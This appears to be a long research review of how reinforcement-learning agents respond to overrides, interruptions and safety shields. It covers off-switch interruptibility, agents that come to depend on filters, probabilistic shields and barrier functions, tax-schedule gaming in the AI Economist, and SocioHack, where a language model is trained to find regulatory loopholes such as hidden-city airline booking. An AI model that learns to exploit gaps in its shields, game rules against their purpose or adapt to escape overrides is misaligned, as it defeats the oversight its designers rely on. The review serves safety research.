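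Q-learning that records executed actions never learns that the governor's override lowers the return from choosing fast. When the governor lets the car go fast, the agent records "fast, 3". When the governor steps in, the agent records "stop, 0", so the bad results count only against stopping. With γ = 0.9, the values converge to 30 for fast, 29 for medium and 27 for stopping, because the target is calculated as if every later step will be fast and earn 3. The agent keeps choosing fast and earns 0.3 per step on average, for a real return of 3 instead of 30.

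A reward maximiser compares what the policies actually earn. Always choosing fast returns 3 and always choosing medium returns 20, so it chooses medium.

The programmer can get the same result from Q-learning by recording the chosen action instead of the executed one. Nine in ten of the entries for fast then have a reward of 0. The value of fast converges to 18.3 and that of medium to 20, so the agent switches to medium. The agent now treats the override as part of the environment, like a slippery road. Langlois and Everitt noted that this works only if the override depends only on the state and what the policy does in that state. The method can't capture a supervisor who also considers how the agent would behave in other states.

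Empirical Sarsa chooses fast too, because the car has only one state and the agent can't steer away from the governor. It behaves differently if the agent first chooses between the governed road and a lane with no governor, where the best it can earn is 1, and then drives for a single step. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value the governed road at 3, take it, choose fast and earn 0.3 on average. Empirical Sarsa correctly predicts that it would earn only 0.3 there, so it takes the lane and earns 1. The reward maximiser takes the governed road at medium speed and earns 2. Empirical Sarsa misses this option because it takes the override into account when choosing a road but not when choosing a speed.

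### Blocks that never fail

The convergence proofs for the three table-based algorithms require the agent to visit every state and carry out every action there infinitely often. A governor that lets through one fast choice in ten allows this, but one that blocks them all doesn't. A Q-learning agent that records executed actions then keeps whatever initial value the programmer gave fast.

Suppose the programmer starts every value at 100, again with γ = 0.9. The value of medium falls towards 92 and the value of stopping towards 90, while fast stays at 100, so the agent keeps choosing fast forever and the governor stops the car every time. If every value starts at 0 instead, medium rises to 20 and the agent drives at medium speed, as if it had learned the limit. Whether the agent stays within the limit therefore depends on an arbitrary starting value. Random exploration, the usual remedy for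 untried actions, doesn't help, because the governor also blocks fast when the agent chooses it at random.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning requires the probability that an interruption works to stay below one, though it may approach one over time. Under one schedule they allowed, about 7 per cent of attempted interruptions would still fail after a million steps. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a shield that is supposed to prevent every accident, because such a shield can't let actions through at that rate.

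### Whisky and gold

An override can also be damage that the agent does to itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid in which an agent earns 50 for reaching a piece of gold and loses 1 for every step. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for a bonus of 5. After drinking, it moves randomly most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold, so the best policy is to walk round the flask.

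Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network, and it drank the whisky. When they replaced its update rule with Sarsa's, it learned to avoid the whisky. Q-learning values the position after the drink as if the agent could still reliably make the best moves from there. By that estimate, the gold is still a short walk away, so the agent gains the bonus and loses almost no reward.

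Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another policy, such as the best one (off-policy). Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction doesn't predict the result. They used a smaller grid and biased the random moves away from the gold. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, although virtual Sarsa is on-policy. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa or an evolution strategy avoided it. In environments with a supervisor, agents trained with the first two algorithms left the supervision alone, while those trained with the other two adapted to it in ways its designers would not have wanted.

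The algorithms that ignored overrides therefore also failed to avoid damaging themselves. Langlois and Everitt concluded that an algorithm can behave well in both cases only if the designer can choose how to treat each intervention. A designer who wants Q-learning to leave an off switch alone can record the executed action in that case. To make it avoid the whisky, the designer can record the chosen action after the drink, so that the random moves count as part of the environment.

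A standard improvement to Q-learning can also make it sensitive to overrides that the basic version ignores. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before it relies on an estimate of the rest. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off because, with three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

Researchers still use the whisky test. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives its agents a written description of the grid that calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention the random moves, so the agents have to discover the danger from experience.

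### Policy-gradient methods

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa apply to small problems in which the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. Developers usually train large models with policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). These adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if its result was better than expected and less likely if its result was worse. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

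Early experiments suggested that policy-gradient methods do not simply ignore overrides. Leike and colleagues found that one such method, A2C, adapted to interruptions that Rainbow ignored. Langlois and Everitt tested an older policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to favour the action worth −1, which made the override pick the others more often, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54, the least of all the methods. Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour precisely to future work.

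The governed car shows that a policy-gradient method can fail to match any single row of the table. Suppose the agent has a preference score for each speed and almost never chooses to stop. After each step, the algorithm compares the reward with the average and adjusts the score of the recorded action. If it records chosen actions, fast earns less than medium, so the agent moves towards medium. If it records executed actions, every override lowers the score for stopping, and each fast step that isn't overridden raises the score for fast. An agent that starts out choosing fast less than about 86 per cent of the time then moves towards medium, while one that starts out choosing it more often moves towards always choosing fast.

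In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They proved that the best achievable return is the same whether a programmer treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For A2C and similar methods with randomised policies, the individual updates are also identical. Either way, the algorithm adjusts the probability of the action the agent chose, so the consequences of an override count towards that choice.

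But an agent can take an override into account and still have no reason to avoid it. If a filter cuts every speed above 50 to 50, choosing 60 and choosing 200 produce the same result. Markgraf and colleagues showed that the agent then gets no signal to move back towards the safe range. Many designers provide that signal by adding a penalty for interventions. The analysis by Markgraf and colleagues leaves out PPO, whose extra modifications would have needed much longer derivations.

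Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, worked with PPO itself, on simulated walking robots. A separate controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that the designers consider safe. If the algorithm treats the controller's actions as the agent's own, it adjusts the policy in the wrong direction on average. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that the following gradient is correct:

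gradient of expected return = average of [(sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps the agent controlled) × return]

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The controller's actions don't depend on those parameters, so they drop out of the sum, but their consequences stay in the return. An agent that follows this gradient is therefore optimising the return it actually gets with the controller in place, as a reward maximiser would. The proof doesn't show that training will reach the best policy, and Daneshmand and colleagues did not claim that their full practical algorithm is free of bias.

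The result also requires that the takeover depend only on the state. The governor in the car intervenes only when the agent chooses fast, so leaving out the overridden steps would remove the evidence that choosing fast is bad. Orseau and Armstrong had already warned that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data would probably introduce its own bias.

Both recent papers deal with control tasks, not language models, but the question of what to record also arises if a filter blocks or rewrites a command that a language model issues during training. If the training program credits the reward to the command the model wrote, the filter is part of the environment and the model can learn from being blocked. If it credits the reward to the replacement, the update may have the same kind of bias as in the governed car.

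### Overrides added or removed after training

All these results assume that the override is in place while the agent learns. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By that definition, the training process of a reinforcement-learning system is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. If engineers fit a governor to the car after training, a policy that learned to drive fast will keep choosing fast and earn 0.3 per step.

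Removing an override after training can be riskier. Suppose the governor was installed because high speed is dangerous, but the rewards don't reflect the danger. Q-learning that recorded executed actions has learned to choose fast, so without the governor the car will go fast every time. The reward maximiser's finished policy still chooses medium, but if training continues, it will learn that fast now earns 3.

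## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents behind safety shields

A policy trained behind a shield may fail without it, and several research groups have tested this by switching the shield off after training. These and other experiments with shielded agents bear on three separate claims. An agent may work close to the boundary of what the shield allows. It may depend on the shield, performing worse or less safely without it. It may also exploit errors in the shield. If a governor limits a car to 50, a driver who keeps the pedal on the floor works at the limit and depends on the governor. A driver who watches the speedometer and stays at 50 also works at the limit but does not depend on the governor. A driver who speeds up in tunnels because the governor loses its signal there exploits an error.

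### From a specification to a set of allowed actions

The original shields are built from written rules. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the four-step construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. An agent has to learn to use as little energy as possible within these rules.

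1. The designers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at every moment, the level is above zero". Software turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that enters an error state when the system breaks one.
2. The designers describe roughly how the surroundings can behave. For the tank, the ranges of inflow and outflow are enough.
3. Software combines the two into a game. The controller picks the valve position, and an opponent picks the flows within their ranges. The software finds every state from which the controller can avoid an error forever, whatever the opponent does.
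4. In each state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

The resulting limits are tighter than the rules. The shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve shut could drain 3. These guarantees hold only if the description in the second step is right. If the inflow reached 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed.

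If the shield replaces unsafe actions after the agent has chosen, instead of ruling them out beforehand, the designer has to decide how to reward the original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The designer can penalise the unsafe choice, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Or the designer can give it the reward earned by the replacement, in which case the agent has no need to learn to avoid it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

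Punishing the agent for proposing unsafe actions hurt performance in one experiment. A robot on a grid had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. In some versions, the agent ranked three actions and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best path, and it gave the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

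### Shields that allow some risk

On slippery ground or among unpredictable opponents, there may be no perfectly safe action. A probabilistic shield calculates how risky each action is and blocks those above a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the agent may take an action with a 4 per cent risk but not one with a 6 per cent risk. If every action's risk exceeds δ, a shield placed before the agent allows only the least risky action.

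*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier design with a relative threshold. The shield allowed an action if δ times its risk was no greater than the lowest risk available, so a higher δ made the shield stricter. With δ = 0.5, an agent whose safest action has a 1 per cent risk may accept a risk of up to 2 per cent, and one whose safest action has a 20 per cent risk may accept up to 40 per cent. This rule always leaves at least one action available, even when every action is dangerous.

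Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the agent's win rate in training from 4 to 84 per cent. In a large maze with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man.

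A shield that limits the risk of each action can still allow a high risk of an accident over the whole run. It calculates the risk of an action by assuming that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards. But the agent may take another permitted risk at the next step, and the shield keeps no record of the first. A shield with a threshold of 5 per cent could allow an agent to take twenty separate risks of 4 per cent, which together give a 56 per cent chance of an accident.

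Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied shields of this kind that ignore past risk. They gave their software the possible moves, but it estimated the probabilities from the agent's experience, using the worst case wherever the estimates were uncertain. In one task, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Later checkpoints were riskier, and the agent could leave early. The researchers kept the threshold at 5 per cent and varied how far ahead the shield calculated risk.

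| Steps the shield looked ahead | Average reward | Chance of an unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a six-step lookahead, almost half the runs were unsafe despite the 5 per cent threshold. A longer lookahead made the agent safer but removed most of its reward. Part of that loss came from the shield's uncertainty about the true probabilities. With a comparison shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 with a 4.5 per cent chance of an unsafe run.

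### How a control barrier function works

A robot that moves continuously needs a limit on its speed and direction rather than a list of moves. A *control barrier function* assigns each position a number h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, h can simply be the distance to the wall. The filter then enforces the condition

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

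Suppose α is 0.5 per second. A robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 1 metre, the maximum is 0.5 metres per second, and at the wall it is zero. The robot therefore slows down as it nears the wall and never crosses it. If the controller commands 3 metres per second towards the wall from 2 metres away, the filter reduces that speed to 1 metre per second and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

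This filter can intervene when the robot is far from the wall. Frequent interventions show that the agent keeps proposing actions beyond its limit, but not necessarily that the robot is close to danger.

Computers control robots in short steps, so a robot can drift slightly past a safety limit between checks. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) proved in *CBF-RL* that, for a simple model of motion, the possible error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

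### Filtering, penalties and safe resets

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers to fly a small quadrotor drone in a figure of eight. When a controller proposes an action, a predictive filter simulates the drone's next moves. It checks whether some sequence of moves starting with that action would keep the drone within its limits and bring it to a region where a backup controller can hold it safely. If no such sequence exists, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that allows one.

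In the main simulation by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure of eight, so the drone could not follow the whole path without breaking the limit. A controller that trains without the filter and then flies with it may keep steering towards the forbidden part of the path. The filter pushes the drone back, the controller steers out again, and the flight becomes jerky and inefficient. Engineers call this *chattering*. The researchers changed training in three ways to prevent it.

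- **Filtering.** The filter corrects unsafe actions during training as well as afterwards. The learning algorithm, PPO, records the action it proposed, not the corrected one.
- **Penalties.** The program subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a chosen weight times the square of the difference between the proposed action and the corrected one. Doubling the size of a correction quadruples the penalty.
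- **Safe resets.** Training consists of many short flights from random starting points. A drone can start within its limits and still be bound to break them, for example if it is near the edge and flying outwards fast. The program therefore draws new starting points until the filter finds one from which it can keep the drone safe.

The researchers trained controllers in simulation, with random variations and noise, and then flew each version five times on a real drone. The highest possible score was 375.

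| Training | Training steps outside the limits | Score on the real drone | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.7% | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| Standard, with a penalty for violations | 14.3% | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 11.9% | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 6.3% | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 2.7% | 305.5 | 154.0 |

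The fall in violations from 47.7 to 2.7 per cent therefore happened in simulated training rather than in real flight. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.

The improvement was not due to the filter alone. With the smallest correction penalty, training violations were only slightly rarer than for a standard controller with a penalty for violations and no filter. That standard controller also flew the most smoothly, while the one with the filter and the smallest penalty was about as jerky as the standard controller with no penalty. Filtering during training prevented many violations, but a substantial penalty was needed to stop most of the chattering. In the main simulation, filtering with the smallest penalty reduced jerkiness from 16.4 to 9.4, and a weight of 100 reduced it to 3.0. A standard controller with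 a penalty for violations did almost as well, at 3.2.

### Switching the filter off

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested the controllers from their main simulation without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
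| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Controllers trained with a weak penalty could barely fly the course without the filter. The penalty probably did too little to discourage unsafe proposals, so the controllers relied on the filter to turn them into workable actions. The controllers had also had almost no practice outside the limits, which a drone soon crosses without a filter.

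With a penalty weight of 10 or more, the average score no longer depended on the filter. Every controller still broke the limits when the filter was off, although those with larger penalties did so less often. A designer who looked only at the score might wrongly conclude that the filter was unnecessary.

Yang and colleagues separated the effect of the filter from that of the reward. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some agents trained behind a barrier filter. Others received a safety reward, which penalised proposed actions that broke the barrier condition or differed from what the filter would have chosen. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither. The researchers then tested all four groups in more than 1,000 random layouts.

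| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Agents trained with only the filter did worse without it than agents that had never had one. Adding the safety reward removed most of this dependence, but the failure rate of agents trained with both the filter and the reward still rose from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent when the filter was off. That difference could matter a great deal for a robot working near people.

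The safety reward accounts for most of these agents' success without the filter, since agents trained with the reward alone succeeded almost as often. Training with the filter made a clearer difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the agents' motion. Agents trained with both the filter and the reward then succeeded without the filter in 91.7 per cent of layouts, compared with 87.6 per cent for agents trained with the reward alone.

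Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation. The real robot then ran without a filter. It walked around obstacles when its commands would have taken it into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. When trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward, the robot caught its feet on those steps. These runs show that the method can work on a real machine, but there were too few to estimate how often it fails.

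Both groups' results support the claim that agents can come to depend on a shield, and how much they depend on it varies with what the designers reward.

### How often the safety controller intervenes

If an agent learns to respect a limit, its safety shield should intervene less often as training goes on. Cao, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), using a simulated cart balancing a pole. A safety controller took over completely whenever the system got too close to the edge of its safe region. It always steered the cart towards position 0, while the learning agent's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. The further the target was from 0, the more the two conflicted.

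Interventions fell at first, but for the targets at 0.1 and 0.2 metres they stopped falling after about 20,000 training steps and remained frequent. The agents' performance deteriorated, and the errors in their estimates of future reward rose sharply. Cao and colleagues concluded that the abrupt takeovers had disrupted learning. These results don't fit the alternative explanation that the agents kept running into the limit because they benefited from it. A steady rate of intervention can therefore mean that training has broken down.

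Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers:

action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × safety controller's action

The safety controller's weight, λ, is close to 0 deep inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the edge, where the controller takes over completely. Training adjusts a parameter p along with the policy, and a higher p makes λ rise closer to the edge. With p = 1, λ is 0.38 when half the safety margin is left. With p = 25, the highest value allowed, λ is almost 0 at that point and still only 0.08 when a tenth of the margin is left.

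With AutoSafe, the weight of the safety controller declined during training for all three targets and in three training runs on a real cart. In the main comparison on the simulated cart, AutoSafe scored 477.7 and abrupt switching 384.5, with no violations under either method. The gap was much larger on a simulated quadrotor, where AutoSafe scored 740.8 and abrupt switching 17.5. Abrupt switching did slightly better than AutoSafe's smoother method at controlling blood glucose.

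The decline in λ may mean that the agent learned to stay further from the edge, or that training raised p so that the safety controller stepped in later. A fall in intervention is therefore not enough to show that an agent is keeping its distance. Cao and colleagues found that p settled at higher values when the target conflicted more with the safety controller. Training could adjust this part of the limit, and loosened it where doing so raised the return. The designers intended this, and the safety controller still took over completely at the edge.

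### Distance from the boundary

The evidence that agents work close to the boundary is mostly indirect. In the gravity task, agents earned more and took more risk when the shield's lookahead was shorter, as expected of optimisers that use whatever room they have. The drone's assigned path led outside its permitted area, so a controller had to approach the limit to score well. Both results fit the theory of binding limits, but neither measures how close the agents came to the boundary.

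Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Each threshold forced the agent to keep a minimum distance from the lava. The shielded agents had few accidents and soon earned high rewards, while unshielded agents earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. The researchers measured accidents and rewards, but not how much further than necessary the shielded agents stayed from the lava.

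Two groups recorded the safety margin during individual runs. Cao and colleagues found that their finished cart controller kept the safety controller's weight, λ, low most of the time, and that λ rose mainly when less than about 30 per cent of the margin was left. Yang and colleagues plotted the barrier value as the real humanoid walked past obstacles. Because these recordings are of trained policies, they can't show whether agents move towards the boundary as they learn. None of the seven groups whose shields and filters are described above tracked the distance to the boundary during training.

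### Errors in the shield

An agent can pass through a gap in a shield without having learned to exploit it. Brorholt and colleagues tested an agent that had to choose one of two roads and follow it for 100 steps. One road was safe, and the other gave more reward but the agent might slip into an unsafe state along the way. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its runs ended unsafely. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, it blocked that road and the agent took the safe one.

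The shield's short view was a serious flaw. But agents with no shield also took the risky road, and their runs ended unsafely just as often. The shielded agents did what they would have done without a shield, so the experiment shows a gap in the shield's protection rather than a learned response to the shield.

The same researchers found a subtler effect in a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane. The agent visited high-reward states more often, so the shield had better estimates for them. Because the shield used pessimistic estimates for unfamiliar states, the high-reward ones looked safer by comparison. The resulting policies collected slightly more reward than those behind a shield given the true probabilities, and they were slightly riskier. The pursuit of reward shifted the limit in the agent's favour, but as a by-product of which states the agent visited. The agent's table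 of action values had no entry for the shield's estimates, so the agent had no direct way to plan how to influence them.

Some shields also fail in ways that don't benefit the agent. Cao and colleagues tested a barrier filter that had to solve an optimisation problem at every step, but it often found no solution near the edge of the safe region. A simulated four-legged robot with this filter broke its limits about 17,500 times during training, compared with about 1,900 times for a robot with no filter. Its return was 12.9, against 601.5 without the filter. An agent that had learned to exploit the filter's fault should have gained from it. The researchers noted that more careful tuning might have improved the filter.

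One older design could reward an agent for influencing its shield. Jansen and colleagues proposed temporarily loosening the shield's threshold when an agent stops making progress, so an agent could unlock riskier actions by stalling. They used this feature in their Pac-Man experiments but did not report that any agent learned to stall.

A direct test of exploitation would use a shield that blocks the dangerous route with the highest reward but mistakenly allows another dangerous route with a slightly lower reward. Unshielded agents would take the first route. If shielded agents learned to take the second, they would have found the nearest unblocked strategy, and the flaw in the shield would explain their choice. None of the seven groups ran such a test. Their experiments provide good evidence of dependence and indirect evidence that agents work near the boundary, but they neither demonstrate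 exploitation nor rule it out.

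## Simulated tax and regulatory systems

Simulations with written rules come closer to showing exploitation than the shield experiments. The learners can read a tax schedule or the text of a regulation, and nothing stops them from complying with the wording while defeating its purpose.

### Alternating high and low incomes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated economy in which both the taxpayers and the tax-setter learn. Agents walk around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Work reduces an agent's reward. In the journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), runs last ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the end of every year, the program taxes each agent on that year's income and shares the revenue equally among all the agents.

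The agents start with no knowledge of taxes. They train with PPO, first in a world without tax and then for a billion steps with it. They can always read the current tax rates, and they can't evade tax because they can't hide income. Agents with high incomes still learned to lower their tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. They paid less in total than if they had earned the same average amount every year.

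Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 every year pays 40 a year. An agent that earns nothing one year and 200 the next pays nothing in the first year and 60 (40 + 20) in the second, an average of 30 a year. Other schedules give different results.

| Rate on first 100 coins | Rate above 100 | Average tax on a steady 100 | Average tax on 0 and 200 in turn |
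|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 40 | 30 |
| 30% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 30 |

Alternating between high and low incomes saves tax only when the rate falls as income rises. The agent then pays a lower rate by merging two years' income into one. It keeps only part of the saving, because it also receives a share of the tax revenue. In a group of four, each coin of tax it avoids reduces that share by a quarter of a coin, so a saving of 10 coins is worth 7.5.

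Agents in this economy could also shift income between years easily, because the penalty for working depended only on the total amount of work. An agent that worked twice as hard one year and rested the next was no worse off than one that worked steadily. This would be harder for a person who has to pay rent every month.

Zheng and colleagues found the alternation under both a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which produced rates that fell as income rose in this economy, and the schedule the tax-setter had learned. They did not find it under a version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise from 10 to 37 per cent. The agents learned in the same way under all three systems, so the shape of the schedule probably explains the difference. Salesforce AI Research, where most of the team worked, also attributed the gaming to lower rates in higher brackets.

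The rates only have to fall over part of the income range. In the journal version, the learned schedule had its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and much lower ones between 160 and 510. Only an agent skilled enough to earn more than 160 coins in a good year could take advantage of that drop.

### How the tax-setter fared

The tax-setter is also a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. At the start of each year it chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets. In the main experiments, its reward was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is 1 if everyone owns the same amount, and productivity is the total number of coins earned. The tax-setter trained alongside the agents, so it could adjust to their tricks.

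The learned schedule still did better than the alternatives. In the 2020 version it scored 16 per cent higher than Saez's formula, the next best system. In the journal version its lead was about 12 per cent with four agents and 8.6 per cent with ten.

The tax-setter achieved this even though agents kept alternating. Zheng and colleagues report that it lost more revenue as gaming increased, although it still collected the most tax overall. Agents could gain nothing by alternating under the US-style schedule, yet that schedule led to lower welfare in the four-agent economy. A rule-maker who cares about the overall outcome may therefore do better with a rule that people can partly game than with one they can't. To measure how much the alternation reduced welfare, researchers would have to keep the learned schedule and prevent agents from moving income between years.

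*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems also depends on how the researchers define welfare and on the assumption that agents can respond only through the actions modelled. A real high earner, for example, might move abroad.

Zheng and colleagues had American participants play a simpler version of the game and paid them according to how well they did. The researchers removed trading because participants found every trading interface too hard to use. The participants often blocked one another's access to wood and stone, which the trained agents had not learned to do. With these players, a learned tax schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity.

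### Firms near a legal threshold

A regulator can also respond to gaming by moving the limit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that use Q-learning to choose among seven strategies, from generous compliance to open violation. The law caps how much risk a firm may take. The paper counts the firms whose risk is no more than 0.045 below the cap, which starts at 0.58.

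| Regulation | Firms just inside the cap | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Clear rule, fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear rule, adjusted after harm or crowding | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear rule, adjusted, with random audit margins and a check on harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Moving the threshold and changing the audit rate hardly affected the crowding. A check on harm itself had a larger effect, without increasing the expected number of audits. When He removed that check from the last design in a smaller set of runs, harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197, almost to the level under the fixed clear rule.

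These results depend heavily on assumptions. He set the costs of each strategy by hand so that staying close to the limit was cheaper than complying by a wide margin, and he assumed that firms copy profitable rivals more readily when a rule is clearer. He presents the simulation as showing that such assumptions are enough to produce crowding, not as an estimate of what real firms do.

### SocioHack

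The firms and taxpayers in these simulations choose from short lists of actions. A language model can propose any plan it can describe, so the space of possible loopholes is much larger. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to score highly under written regulations in SocioHack, a test bed of 72 environments in three subsets.

- **Historical (32 environments).** The researchers took real rules with known loopholes and removed the fixes that came later. One example is the US rule on share sales that company insiders schedule in advance.
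- **Synthetic (20).** A language model wrote new regulations around ten common types of loophole, such as behaviour that gathers just inside a threshold. People then checked and refined them.
- **Fictional (20).** A language model moved the synthetic cases to invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, but kept the scores and the logic of the rules.

The historical fixes provide a practical way to judge whether a strategy defeats a rule's purpose. If a model proposes a strategy that one of these fixes later blocked, the rule-makers themselves came to regard that strategy as a loophole.

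The model receives the regulation, a role, a list of what earns and loses points, and an instruction to pursue a high score. In a social media environment, for instance, it earns a point per 1,000 views, loses 10 points if the platform removes its content, and loses 100 if the platform suspends its account. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. It can't see the list of actions the simulator recognises, their consequences or the answer key.

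Each round of training has four steps.

1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes six plans in ordinary language.
2. Another language model, Gemini-3-flash, simulates society's response. It matches each plan to actions on the hidden list, works out their consequences and adds up the points.
3. The training program turns the points into rewards and adjusts the first model.
4. Gemini-3-flash writes a patch for each successful exploit, which is a new rule against it. The patches go into the model's instructions for the next round.

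A standard run lasts ten rounds, so the model writes 60 plans for each environment. The reward for a plan is

R = η + q

The number η is 0 if the plan breaks a patch or is malformed, 0.5 if it is valid but doesn't beat the best score so far, and 1 if it does. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the plan's score ranks among the valid plans in its group. A plan with η = 0 gets no reward.

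Suppose the best score so far is 300 and a group contains three plans. The first would score 500 but breaks a patch, while the other two are valid and score 350 and 200. If the ranking gives the valid plans q = 1 and q = 0, the three rewards are 0, 2 and 0.5. Training compares each reward with the group's average of 0.83, so it makes plans like the one that scored 350 more likely and plans like the other two less likely.

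The extra half-point for a new record encourages the model to keep looking for something better, and the patches rule out the exploits it has already used. A company that trained a model on business results might not include such a bonus or tell the model about every closed loophole. SocioHack may therefore make the model search more persistently than ordinary training would.

### What training added

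Liu and colleagues compared this training with three methods that used the same model without training it, giving each method the same number of plans. In plain sampling, the model writes each plan independently, without any patches in its prompt. In repeated prompting, it writes plans with the growing list of patches in its prompt. In evolutionary search, a language model combines and alters high-scoring plans. The table gives each method's recall, the share of known fixes that matched at least one strategy it found.

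| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training did best on the historical rules, and its strategies were the most likely to correspond to a real loophole. Of these strategies, 90.85 per cent matched a historical fix, compared with 84.34 per cent for plain sampling. But plain sampling from the untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes, and training added only 7.5 percentage points.

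In an environment about airline tickets, for example, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model suggested booking a cheap flight to a city beyond the real destination and getting off at the stopover. It advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final stop, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. According to the automated judge, this plan matched nine of the ten fixes in the answer key.

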